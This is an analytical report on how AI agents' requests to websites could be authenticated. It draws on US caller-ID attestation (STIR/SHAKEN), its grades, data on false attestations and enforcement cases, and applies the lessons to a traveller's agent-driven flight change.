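Once websites can recognize agents, they can refuse them for commercial as well as security reasons. Flanagan observes that agents threaten some existing businesses when they compare prices and complete purchases without showing users ads. One of Cloudflare's new controls lets websites block some agents only on pages with ads. A retailer could use the same signatures to exclude a competitor's shopping agent.

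The companies that maintain lists of trusted agents gain power too. Agent Community complains that operators must apply to Cloudflare's programmes, meet its policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents that later send little or no traffic. It concedes that this is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers. But a new booking company with 50 customers may send too little traffic to qualify, and it may struggle to find more customers if websites turn its agent away. Web Bot Auth doesn't require such a list, since any operator can publish a key and any website can check it. But a small website would probably rather use its security provider's list than investigate thousands of unfamiliar operators.

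Amazon's suit against Perplexity tested whether an agent's maker has to accept a website's refusal to let the agent in. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. The companies' public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of passing the assistant off as a person using an ordinary browser, and said that agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision to exclude them. Perplexity answered that a user's agent has the same rights as the user, so a shopper who may buy something on Amazon may have software buy it for her.

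In March, Amazon won an injunction that kept Perplexity's assistant, Comet, out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on August 4. US hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. According to Rijo, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), much depended on how Comet works. It runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

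Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant does far more than a browser that passively displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The court didn't choose between the comparisons. It did say that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

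Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has lost the injunction, but the suit is still undecided because the appeals judges had sent the case back to the district court. Amazon can still set rules for its store through its terms of service.

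The ruling probably helps the companies in Ana's chain less than it helps Perplexity, because the tool provider's gateway connects to the airline from its own servers. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning relied on Perplexity's servers not making that kind of connection. An assistant that runs in a browser on Ana's laptop would be in a much stronger position. It would also be harder to identify, because it would impersonate her, using her login and internet connection.

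An operator therefore has a reason not to sign. If its agent identifies itself, a retailer can block it, while a rival's agent that looks like an ordinary customer gets through. Airlines could reward signing, for example with higher request limits or a direct connection that is faster than clicking through web pages. This might persuade large operators, but it won't get every agent to identify itself. Loosemore, in *Know Your Agent* (2026), advises services to check the evidence when an agent provides it, and to limit important actions whether or not it does. The airline could cap what anyone can spend on a change, ask Ana to confirm anything unusual, and give her a receipt and a way to undo the change. These precautions would still work if the airline had mistaken her agent for Ana.

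## Having each carrier grade what it knows: caller-ID attestation

Most of the evidence described so far is all or nothing. A company that can't show who authorized a request must either leave the question open or claim more than it knows. The tool provider in Ana's chain has this problem, because it knows that the booking company sent the request but has no first-hand knowledge of Ana. With graded attestation, it could sign a statement of exactly that, and the airline could decide how much to rely on it. A weak grade might be enough for a free seat change, while a $280 charge might need a stronger one, or a message asking Ana to confirm.

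Under STIR/SHAKEN, a caller-ID system used by telephone companies in the United States and Canada, the company that puts a call onto the network signs a statement about the caller's number and grades its own knowledge A, B or C. *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019) presents the grades as a transitional measure, because many calls at the time had no authentication. Without grades, a company that carries calls from abroad would have had to either vouch for callers it didn't know or sign nothing. With a C, the company can say that it doesn't know the caller, and its signature still shows where the call entered the network, so an investigator knows whom to ask next.

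### Why caller ID needed signatures

Internet calling made caller ID easy to falsify, because the caller's software can often set the number that the recipient sees. Robocallers, who use software to dial people in bulk, began displaying numbers similar to the victim's own, and later the numbers of government agencies. Telephone companies couldn't block every call that displayed another line's number, because an airline's call centre, for example, may legitimately display the airline's main number while calling from a different line.

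The TRACED Act, which became US law in December 2019, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make telephone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN in the parts of their networks that use internet technology. The FCC gave large companies until June 30, 2021, and many smaller ones longer. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is the IETF group that wrote the signing protocols. Two industry bodies, the SIP Forum and the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), developed SHAKEN, the set of rules that lets carriers apply those protocols consistently.

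### One call from start to finish

Suppose Example Air's call centre rings Ana to tell her that her flight is late.

1. The call centre's equipment sends its telephone company a message asking to set up the call. The message contains Ana's number and the number that the airline wants her to see.
2. The telephone company, here the originating provider, authenticates its customer, perhaps by a password, a device or a fixed connection. It checks whether this customer may use the number, and chooses a grade.
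3. It puts both numbers, the time and the grade into a small token called a PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token) and signs it. The token goes into the message's Identity header, along with the address of the company's certificate.
4. Any telephone companies in the middle pass the header on unchanged.
5. Ana's telephone company, the terminating provider, fetches the certificate and verifies the signature. It also compares the numbers and the time in the token with those in the message.
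6. It feeds the result and the grade to its call analytics, the software that helps it decide whether to block a call or label it as spam.

The contents of the token look like this:

```json
{
  "attest": "A",
  "dest": { "tn": ["12155550131"] },
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "orig": { "tn": "12155550121" },
  "origid": "123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000"
}
```

The token holds the grade in `attest`, Ana's number in `dest`, the time of signing in `iat` and the airline's number in `orig`. If someone along the way replaces the airline's number in the message with a bank's, the message no longer matches the token.

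Ana's telephone company can't check the grade this way. Wendt and Barnes explain that nothing in the call message corresponds to the grade, so it only carries information from the signer to the recipient. The signature proves which company gave the call an A and that nobody raised it from a C along the way. To judge whether the A was justified, Ana's telephone company would need the signing company's customer records, which it can't see.

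The last field, `origid`, identifies where in the originating provider's network the call came from. Only that provider can interpret it, for example to trace a call when asked. Wendt and Barnes recommend a new value for every call, so that outsiders can't link a caller's calls. ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* instead recommends a lasting value, so that analytics can detect when thousands of calls under different numbers share a source. For private customers and small businesses, it suggests a value that the provider doesn't assign permanently. Agent operators face the same tradeoff when they choose identifiers.

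### The tests for A, B and C

The grades depend on what the signing company knows:

| Grade | Did the signer put the call onto the internet-based telephone network? | Has it identified and authenticated its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not: it received the call from another network | No | No |

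If the airline got the displayed number from the telephone company that carries its call, that company can give the call an A. If the airline got the number elsewhere and offers no proof that it may use the number, the call gets a B. A call that arrives from abroad through an international gateway gets a C. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes rules and describes the current system, a provider may also use C when it can't meet the tests for A or B.

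The rules for when a provider may assign a C aren't entirely settled. ATIS would allow it when an originating provider hasn't established who its customer is, which could happen with some prepaid services. But the FCC cites guidance from the system's governing body that lists a C from an originating provider as an example of an improper grade. The three grades themselves look stable, since the replacement Wendt and Barnes (2026) have drafted for their standard keeps all three.

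"Customer" means whoever buys service directly from the signer, so an A can cover a caller the signer has never heard of. If the call centre buys service from a reseller, the reseller is the customer. When the signer has assigned the number to the reseller, or the reseller has shown that it may use the number, ATIS says the signer can give an A without checking who uses the reseller's service. Otherwise, the reseller should assure the signer that it can trace the caller and that the caller may use the number.

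The meaning of "verified" can also vary by provider, because the standard lets each one decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. According to the standard, a provider's reputation may depend on how strict it is. A provider might check its own assignment records or rely on a business agreement. The FCC believes some providers interpret this freedom too broadly and wants to specify which kinds of proof are acceptable.

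The grades don't show whether a call is honest or wanted. A fraudster who registers a company and rents a number can pass all three tests for an A, while Ana's aunt, calling from abroad on her own phone, may get a C. The header contains only a number, not the customer's name.

A low grade can still harm an honest caller if analytics treat it as a warning. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that telephone companies might then block them or mark them as spam. The more often this happens, the more reason companies have to inflate their grades, which would defeat the purpose of letting them admit what they don't know.

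### Who may sign

Anyone can generate a key and sign a token containing an A, so Ana's telephone company has to know that the signer is a real provider. It relies on a closed system of certificates for this. ATIS's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2025) sets out the roles in that system.

Each country or region has one Governance Authority, which decides who may obtain certificates and who may issue them. A Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv in the United States, applies those rules. It approves the Certification Authorities (there were 11 in April) and gives each qualifying telephone company a signed token containing its official code. This provider token is separate from the PASSporT, which a company creates for each call.

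Example Air's telephone company would present its provider token to any approved Certification Authority and receive a certificate for its signing key. When Ana's telephone company checks a call, it confirms that the certificate came from an authority on iconectiv's list. Certificates expire, so each company must present its provider token again to get a new one. A company that has lost its authorization can't renew, and a shared list of cancelled certificates lets other companies reject its old certificate before it expires.

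This is stricter than Web Bot Auth, where any operator can publish a key on its own website. A telephone company's certificate shows that somebody has admitted the company to the system. However, nobody in the system approves individual grades before they go out, and the FCC says many calls carry grades they shouldn't have.

Under current US federal regulations (eCFR), a telephone company may hire a specialist to sign calls, but the company must decide every grade itself, the specialist must use the company's certificate, and the two must put the arrangement in writing. This keeps the signature with the company that is supposed to know the facts behind the grade. A similar rule would help with agents, whose web requests sometimes carry only the signature of the firm that rents out the browser.

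Usually only one company grades a call. ATIS says that companies in the middle shouldn't give an A or a B, because they can't authenticate the caller. If a call reaches them without a header, perhaps because it passed through older equipment that can't carry one, they can sign it with a C. If it already has a header, a second one probably adds little and may leave the terminating provider unsure which to believe.

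The system also works less well across national borders, because each country's certificates lead back to its own authorities and a gateway may not be able to verify a header from abroad. Canada has its own governance authority, and Britain's regulator decided in 2024 not to adopt STIR/SHAKEN. Agents' requests often cross borders, so an international version for agents would need agreements between authorities from the start.

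### A signed record of a diverted call

The signature covers the called number to stop people from reusing headers. Without this protection, Ana could copy the header from the airline's call and attach it to her own call to a colleague, Raj, who would then see the airline's number with a valid A. Because the token contains Ana's number as the destination, Raj's telephone company can detect that it doesn't match the number called. But it would see the same mismatch if Ana had forwarded her calls to Raj.

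Peterson (2021), in *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension for Diverted Calls*, deals with this by adding a second token. When Ana's telephone company forwards the airline's call, it signs a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "dest": { "tn": ["12155550142"] },
  "div": { "tn": "12155550131" },
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "orig": { "tn": "12155550121" }
}
```

The new destination, `dest`, is Raj's number, and `div` is Ana's number, where the call was going before. The caller is still the airline.

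Ana's telephone company must sign with a certificate that covers Ana's number, because it is redirecting her calls. It doesn't need authority over the airline's number. It must also leave the original token in the message and copy the caller's number exactly. It doesn't copy the grade, so the A remains only in the token of the company that gave it, and nobody can turn another company's C into an A by forwarding the call.

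If Raj has forwarded his phone too, his telephone company adds a third token. The last company to receive the call works backwards to the original token, matching the `div` number in each token with the `dest` number in an earlier one, and verifies every signature. If the caller's number differs in any token, the company rejects the whole chain. It should also check the age of the original token, because otherwise an attacker could attach a fresh diversion to an old call. Peterson suggests that a window of about three hours might be long enough even for a call transferred well after it began. For systems that can't carry several headers, a variant puts each earlier token inside the next one.

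Diversion records give the final recipient much better evidence than ordinary token exchange does. In Ana's chain, the airline had only the last issuer's account of the earlier hops. With diversion records, each company that redirects a call signs for its own change, and the recipient can compare that change with the original statement. This method is probably the most useful thing that designers of agent systems could borrow from telephone companies, because an intermediary can change something without destroying the evidence of what it received.

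### When another company assigned the number

Example Air might get its main number from one telephone company and send each call through whichever of several others is cheapest. The company that assigned the number could vouch for it but never handles the call. The company that carries the call knows the airline but has no record of assigning the number, so it should normally give the call a B.

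The FCC calls this a knowledge gap, meaning the company that has to sign a claim lacks first-hand knowledge of what it is signing. The FCC describes a second gap, in which the caller buys service from a reseller and the signer knows only the reseller. If there is a chain of resellers, the signer may be several steps away from the caller. Both gaps can affect the same call.

Delegate certificates can close the first gap. Peterson's *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) Certificate Delegation* describes a design in which the company that assigned the airline its number also issues it a certificate for that number. The certificate can't cover more numbers than the issuer's own. A company that controls 212-555-1000 through 212-555-1999 could give one customer a certificate for the hundred numbers from 1500 to 1599 and another a certificate for 1824 alone. A customer may divide its range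 further if its certificate allows this. The terminating provider checks the whole chain of certificates, much as an airline would check a token whose scope each holder can only narrow.

The airline can use its own certificate to sign its calls, whichever company carries them, or let the carrier hold the key and sign for it. It can also show the carrier the certificate to prove its right to the number, so the carrier can give the call an A on better evidence than the airline's word. Peterson argues that without some such mechanism, carriers may have to sign for numbers their certificates don't cover, and the terminating provider would struggle to tell those calls from malicious spoofing.

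ATIS's *Study of Full Attestation Alternatives for Enterprises and Business Entities* (2020) compares delegate certificates with several other ways to supply the missing information. A newer IETF draft, *VESPER* (2026), builds on delegate certificates to record that a provider has given a particular organization the right to use a number. The FCC has proposed recognizing delegate certificates as proof for some A grades, but it also asked how widely companies use them, so adoption is uncertain. They also don't identify the person behind a reseller unless the reseller cooperates.

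### Ana's request as a telephone call

Some of these parts fit Ana's flight change quite well:

| Caller ID | Ana's request | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Originating provider | The platform | Well: each deals directly with its customer |
| Caller's number | Booking QX7P2M | Partly: each is something a person may have a right to use |
| Terminating provider | The airline | Partly: the airline must carry out the request, not just deliver it |
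| Companies in the middle | The router, booking company and gateway | Badly: they may rewrite the request |
| Diversion record | A signed record of the flight that the booking agent chose | Partly: the agent changes more than a destination |
| Delegate certificate | A permission from the airline that Ana's agents can pass on | Fairly well, for access to the booking |
| Governance Authority | Nobody yet | No match |

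The platform has the same gap in its knowledge. It knows which account Ana used, but it may be unable to confirm that the booking is hers, because the airline assigned it. By the telephone tests, the platform would give her request a B. The airline can check more than a terminating provider can, because it has the booking in its own records. It still has to match the platform's Ana to its own passenger, which it could do using a permission it gave her when she logged in.

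It is harder to decide which grade the gateway should give. If the booking company counts as the tool provider's customer, as a reseller does on the telephone network, the gateway has an identified customer and could claim a B. If it counts as another carrier, the gateway should give a C. On the telephone network, the answer depends on whether a call arrives through a customer's connection or one between carriers, but agent companies have no such distinction. A booking agent can be one company's customer and another's supplier within the same task, so two gateways with the same information might give different grades.

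There is also no organization that could admit companies to the system or throw them out. Telephone numbers come from a regulated supply, and the FCC can order every US telephone company to follow one standard. But anyone can start a booking agent, often without needing a regulator's permission.

A more basic difference is that caller-ID attestation covers a caller's right to use a number, while an agent has to show permission for a particular act. The airline's right to its main number lasts for years and one company has a record of it, so a telephone company can check that record in advance and rely on it for thousands of calls. Ana's right to change her booking is similar, but it covers both a move to Friday for $280 and a move to Sunday for $450, and only her instruction shows which one she wants. The platform received that instruction a moment ago, in ordinary language, and relied on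 a model to interpret it.

The platform could therefore pass all three tests for an A, faithfully adapted to agent requests, and still send the wrong request. It put the request onto the network, knows Ana, and has verified that the booking is hers, but she may not have agreed to pay $450.

Diversion records would help only if the platform signed Ana's actual terms at the start. The booking company could then keep that statement, add its own signed record that it had turned "Friday, at most $300" into flight EX412 at $280, and pass both to the gateway so that the airline could compare them. A telephone company only has to check whether two numbers are the same, but the airline would have to judge whether the chosen flight is a fair reading of what Ana asked for. That is easy when she gives a date and a price, and much harder when she asks for "a cheap weekend somewhere warm".

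Caller ID can leave this judgment to the person who answers. The PASSporT covers who is calling whom and when, but not what the caller says. If the airline's call centre rings Ana with an A attestation and asks for her card number, she can hang up. But when her agent's request reaches the airline, the booking software may charge the card before anyone has looked at the request.

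## Whether the caller-ID grades told the truth

An airline that let its booking software act on a grade would need the grade to be right. American telephone companies have been grading calls since 2021, so caller ID is probably the best available test of whether companies honestly report what they know when they earn money from the traffic. Grades have often been lost on the way or been false when they arrived.

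Most of the figures come from companies that benefit when telephone companies worry about robocalls. TransNexus sells software for signing calls and stopping robocalls, and Transaction Network Services (TNS) sells call analytics.

### How many calls arrive with a grade

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's telephone company, according to TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). That was the highest share since TransNexus began publishing monthly figures in April 2021, and it was up from 44.5% in TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). The figures cover calls that hundreds of telephone companies using TransNexus's products received from other companies, so they aren't a random sample of American calls.

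TransNexus mainly blames older equipment. Many older networks use time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each call a fixed slot on a circuit. The signalling system they use to set up calls has no place for the Identity header. Where an internet-based network meets an older one, the connecting equipment copies the telephone numbers across and drops the rest. If the call later returns to an internet-based network, the equipment there writes a new message without the original token.

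The next company may then sign the call with a C. A call from Example Air's call centre to Ana could start with a well-founded A, pass through one old switch, and reach her with a C. That C would be accurate, but her telephone company couldn't tell it from a C on a call from an unknown caller abroad.

Large carriers lose far fewer signatures than small ones. TNS (2026) reports that in 2025, 85% of traffic between seven top carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, was signed, against 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers. The share between smaller carriers fell by nearly 25% in 2024, according to TNS (2025). TNS says that small carriers are slower to replace old networks because of cost and a lack of technical staff. A month before it published the 2025 figures, TNS launched a service to help them replace those networks.

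An advocacy group's analysis of the FCC's database is consistent with this. Public Interest Network (2025) found that fewer companies had installed anti-robocall technology and procedures on their whole network than a year earlier. Because it counted companies rather than calls, a tiny carrier had the same weight as Verizon, and the share of signed calls could rise in 2026 without contradicting the finding.

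Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus wrote in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) that it suspected some signers of sending calls through older networks "to launder their identity". Its evidence was indirect. It told the FCC, in a filing summarized in its *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, that the number of authorized signers had been growing while the share of calls that arrived signed was falling. The share has since recovered, which weakens the inference a little. The FCC has the same concern, and agent systems would probably face the same problem. A gateway that rewrites Ana's request in the airline's format can drop an earlier company's attestation, as an old switch does, and the airline wouldn't know whether the gateway did so on purpose.

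### What the August figures add up to

TransNexus also counts the calls at each grade that its customers' systems identify as robocalls. The first two columns of figures below are from TransNexus, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls at this grade | Robocalls per 10,000 calls of all kinds | Share of graded robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 | 39% |
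| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 | 45% |

A call graded C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as a call graded A, the highest grade. But more than four times as many calls got an A as got a C, so about 39% of the graded robocalls had an A.

A C grade is also a poor reason to block a call. If Ana's telephone company had blocked every call graded C, out of 10,000 calls it would have stopped 62 robocalls and about 738 other calls, perhaps including one from her aunt abroad.

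A's 39% share of robocalls counts only calls with one of the three grades. Those make up 47.5% of calls, but TransNexus says that 54.8% were signed, and it doesn't explain the 7.3-point gap, which was only 3 points in February. Perhaps the software couldn't read or verify the tokens on some calls. TransNexus also gives an overall robocall rate of 3.2% "among all calls". If that means all signed calls, about 5% of the unexplained ones were robocalls, and A's share of signed robocalls drops to 31%. If it includes unsigned calls, A's share of all robocalls is about 17%. The ranking of the grades is the same either way, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which calls it covers.

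The risk at each grade also changes over time. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, the robocall rate at B fell by 14.4 points in a month, after rising sharply that autumn. The November rate must therefore have been at least 14.4%, nearly four times the rate the following August. A telephone company that decided in summer how much to trust B-grade calls would have badly misjudged them by winter.

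An A on a robocall can be accurate. A pharmacy can use software to dial its customers from its own number, and a fraudster can rent a number and use it openly. In joint comments to the FCC with two other groups, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) argued that even calls with the highest grade aren't always safe, because callers can rent numbers temporarily. TNS describes a related trick, the SIM box, which lets scammers start calls inside a mobile carrier's trusted network and get an A. The carrier may well have issued the number on the SIM card, in which case the A could be accurate about the number. To find out whether companies grade truthfully, we need to look at calls where the displayed number is known to be wrong.

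### Grades on numbers known to be false

The American Bankers Association (2026) and seven other financial trade groups gave the FCC an analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed numbers belonging to 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. The FCC reports that more than half of the calls had a grade of A or B. The banks have an interest in this result, since criminals impersonate them and the banks want telephone companies to do more about it.

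The figure doesn't show how often the signers were wrong, because it combines A and B grades. An A on one of these calls is false, since the caller had no right to the number, but a B may be true because it doesn't vouch for the number. The figure also covers only calls already known to be spoofed, so it can't show what share of all A grades are false, which is what Ana's telephone company would want to know when she gets a call.

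TNS has a cleaner test, which looks at calls that display an invalid number. No customer can have a right to such a number, so an A on one of these calls must be wrong. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while carriers outside the top tier gave an A to 57% of theirs. A separate TNS publication gives a 2025 figure of "up to 13%" of traffic using invalid numbers, but doesn't separate carriers by size. These are percentages of calls from invalid numbers, which may be a small part of all calls. TNS also sells tools for detecting such calls.

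I take the contrast to be more informative than either number.

The two groups of carriers use the same three grades with the same definitions, and one group gave A's to invalid numbers about seven times as often as the other. Some of the difference may come from the customers they serve, but a carrier that gives an A to an invalid number can't have checked the number properly.

The companies with the highest share of robocalls in their traffic don't give their own calls lower grades. In August, the ten worst signers in TransNexus's data gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The proportion was the same for all graded calls (33.8 out of 47.5), so the share of A's didn't distinguish these ten companies from signers overall. In TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), the ten worst gave an A to 98.6%. The ranking is monthly, so the ten companies may have changed, and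 such a large difference is a reason not to rely much on either month's figure.

### The fake Biden calls

The best-documented false grades were given to calls made before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. On January 21, two days before the vote, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters with a recorded AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic organizer who was running a write-in campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls.

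The calls passed through a chain much like Ana's. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life Corporation's equipment. The two companies were under the same ownership. Life sent 3,978 of the calls to Lingo Telecom, which gave each one an A and put them onto the public network.

Lingo first said that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls that way. After a subpoena, it said instead that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page checkbox form that Lingo had drafted and Life had completed in July 2021. In the form, Life promised to identify its customers and stated that it had a verified association with whatever numbers it used. The form didn't mention the organizer's number, and Lingo had nothing else that connected Life to that number.

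The FCC's settlement, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), makes Lingo look somewhat less careless. Lingo had also researched Life in the past and had 16 years of experience with its traffic. This was decent evidence of who its customer was and would have supported a B grade, but it wasn't evidence that Life, or Life's customer's customer, was entitled to use this number.

Lingo's reading of the rules had some basis, since the industry standard lists a business agreement among the ways a company may establish that its customer can use a number. But the FCC decided that a general agreement shifting the whole responsibility to the customer wasn't enough. In May 2024 it proposed a penalty of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls its staff had verified. Shortly before, Lingo had disclosed that it gave an A to 13,235 calls from Life displaying the same number, but the FCC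 hadn't had time to check this and left the extra calls out of its calculation. In August, Lingo admitted the main facts and settled for $1 million.

The FCC argues that the false A's made other companies less likely to block the calls or label them as suspicious. That seems right, but the FCC doesn't estimate the effect, and nobody can say how many fewer voters would have heard the message if Lingo had given the calls a B.

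A tool provider could easily make Lingo's mistake with Ana's request. It might have a long relationship with the booking company and a contract in which the booking company promises that every traveller has approved every change. If the gateway gave Ana's request a top grade based on that promise, the airline would receive a strong claim about Ana from a company that had checked only the booking company.

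### Why companies give the wrong grade

In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC gives two different main causes for improper grades. It calls a lack of specificity about acceptable practices "the primary cause", but a paragraph later it calls the presence of "bad actor providers" the "main driver". These explanations suggest different remedies, since a clearer rule mainly helps companies that want to follow it.

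Vague criteria were certainly part of the problem in Lingo's case, but they can't explain an A grade for an invalid number, which is wrong however the criteria are read.

Some of the other inaccurate grades arise because carriers don't always know whether a customer has the right to use a number. A carrier that didn't assign the number should normally give a B, but a customer whose calls are legitimate may press for an A. The carrier then has to find outside evidence, accept the customer's word or risk losing the business.

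Resellers create the other gap, where the rules can allow a signer to give a call an A without knowing who is calling. The FCC thinks fraudsters exploit both gaps to hide from the company that signs their calls. It doesn't estimate how many wrong grades either gap causes.

The other explanation is money. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that originating carriers earn more when they carry more traffic, whatever its quality. A higher grade may help calls get through, and the people who receive them bear most of the harm if the grade is false. The FCC also worries that some companies sell higher grades, or threaten customers with lower ones unless they buy another product. It asked for evidence, so it doesn't seem to know whether these practices are common.

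Companies may also grade calls too low so that the calls attract less scrutiny, according to evidence given to the FCC by ZipDX, a conferencing company that also runs a robocall surveillance tool. This probably works because a C implies that the call came from somebody else, so the signer looks like a mere carrier. Lingo's later record shows how hard it is to judge whether a grade is too low. In the six months before April 2025, ZipDX identified 120 suspicious calls that Lingo had signed, all with a C, according to the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force's *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025). The task force, a group of state attorneys general, took the C's to mean that Lingo had received the calls unsigned from other companies. If so, the grades were correct, and the complaint was that Lingo kept accepting such calls.

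Some evidence favours the FCC's second explanation, that a few bad companies cause most of the damage. ZipDX found that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problematic calls it analyzed, while the FCC's robocall database lists more than 10,000 companies. But ZipDX counted problematic calls rather than wrong grades, and TNS's figure of 8% at certain top carriers suggests that wrong grades also occur at reputable companies.

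### What can be said for the grades

The companies that use the system mostly want to repair it. The VON Coalition's *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025) call it an important tool "among many" against robocalls. Numeracle complains about the carriers but considers the system fundamentally sound.

The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well the system works. In its first report, in 2022, it considered only whether the system could authenticate caller-ID information, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). Before the second report, the FCC asked the public whether it should also consider the system's effect on spoofed calls or on illegal robocalls generally. The FCC cites that second report, from 2025, both for the system's usefulness in call analytics and for the risk that improper grades can lead companies to block or label the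 wrong calls.

The strongest evidence for the grades is that risk rises from A to B to C in both July and August. That is what one would hope to see if the grades contained real information, even with many errors. However, the same pattern could appear if the grades said nothing beyond which kind of company had signed the call. Suppose there are only two carriers, and that within each one the robocall rate is the same at every grade:

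| Carrier | Calls with an A | Robocalls among them | Calls with a C | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Small | 100 | 10 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) | 400 | 31 (7.8%) |

These numbers are invented, but the bottom row closely resembles TransNexus's real figures. In this example, a telephone company that already knew who had signed a call would learn nothing more from the grade. Reality is probably somewhere in between. TNS reports that 93% of the signed traffic between the top carriers had an A in 2025, so the A's in any national sample must come disproportionately from large companies with many ordinary subscribers.

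The signature is useful even if the grade isn't. According to TransNexus's summary of its filing, the VON Coalition suggested that investigators could save time by starting with the signer instead of working backwards from the recipient. ZipDX proposed that telephone companies record how each signer's calls turn out and rely on that record. In the Biden case, the industry's tracing group had identified Lingo by the end of January, and the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter on February 6, 16 days after the calls. The FCC doesn't say how much the signatures sped this up. None of this works for a call whose signature was lost in an old network.

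### What would settle the question

The existing figures don't show whether the grading scale or the checking is at fault, because the companies that see the calls don't see the records behind the grades. TransNexus and TNS know the grade and can often tell what kind of call it was, but the signer has the customer's file, and another company may have the record of who was assigned the number.

An audit could check both whether the grades were correct and whether the calls were wanted. Auditors would draw a random sample of signed calls from each of many signers, including some at every grade, and ask each signer what it knew when it signed. They would check the answer against the customer file and the number's assignment record, and mark each grade as correct, too high or too low. Investigators who had not seen the grades would classify the calls as wanted, unwanted or fraudulent.

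If correct A's had very little fraud and false A's had a lot, the scale would be sound and the checking would be at fault. If correct A's had nearly as much fraud as correct C's from the same signer, better checking wouldn't help much, because a customer's right to a number would be a weak predictor of fraud. The auditors should also count the A's that followed the rules although the signer knew only a reseller, since those would be failures of the definition that even careful checking couldn't prevent.

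The invalid-number figures suggest that weak checking is a large part of the problem, but probably not all of it, because callers can also use rented numbers and SIM boxes. A cheaper study could narrow this down by comparing Lingo's calls before and after August 2024 with those of similar carriers. Lingo's settlement allows it to give an A only when it supplied the number itself, so the comparison would show whether a strict rule makes an A more reliable or whether the fraud moves to a lower grade or another company.

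Better data on individual companies may come from a scorecard the FCC is considering, which would measure how well telephone companies deal with illegal robocalls. Keith (2026) reported the proposal in September in *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*. But Kerbs (2026) objects in *The FCC Robocall Scorecard Should Grade the Whole Call Path* that it would cover only retail carriers and leave out the upstream companies where illegal calls enter the network. An auditor would most need to see the customer files of those upstream companies.

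## Catching and punishing false attestations

American regulators ask telephone companies about one suspicious call at a time, and they can cut off a company that doesn't answer. Nobody routinely checks the companies' customer files to see whether the grades they assigned were right.

### Tracing a call back

Suppose Ana gets a call that displays her bank's number, and the caller asks for her password. In a traceback, an investigator asks Ana's telephone company which company handed it the call. Her company checks its records and names the previous company, and the investigator asks that company the same question. This continues until a company replies that the call came from its own customer and identifies the customer. The Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom set up, runs tracebacks under FCC oversight. If the call has a signature, the investigator can start with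 the signer, but a signer that received the call from another company still has to name that company.

A traceback stops at the first company that doesn't reply. The FCC's main tool for getting companies to reply is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which holds more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Every company that carries calls must file a description of how it fights robocalls and certify, under penalty of perjury, that it will answer traceback requests within 24 hours. Companies may take calls directly only from others in the database, so the FCC can cut a company off by deleting its filing.

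On November 13, the FCC deleted the filings of eight companies and gave the rest of the industry two days to stop taking their calls, as Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reported. The FCC's *Advantage Investors LLC* (2026), an order from August, lists the requests that each company ignored. The case against Advantage Investors itself went like this:

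- **February 27, 2024:** The company receives the first of 12 traceback requests, all within eight days, that it never answers.
- **August 7, 2025:** The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025) sends it a warning letter.
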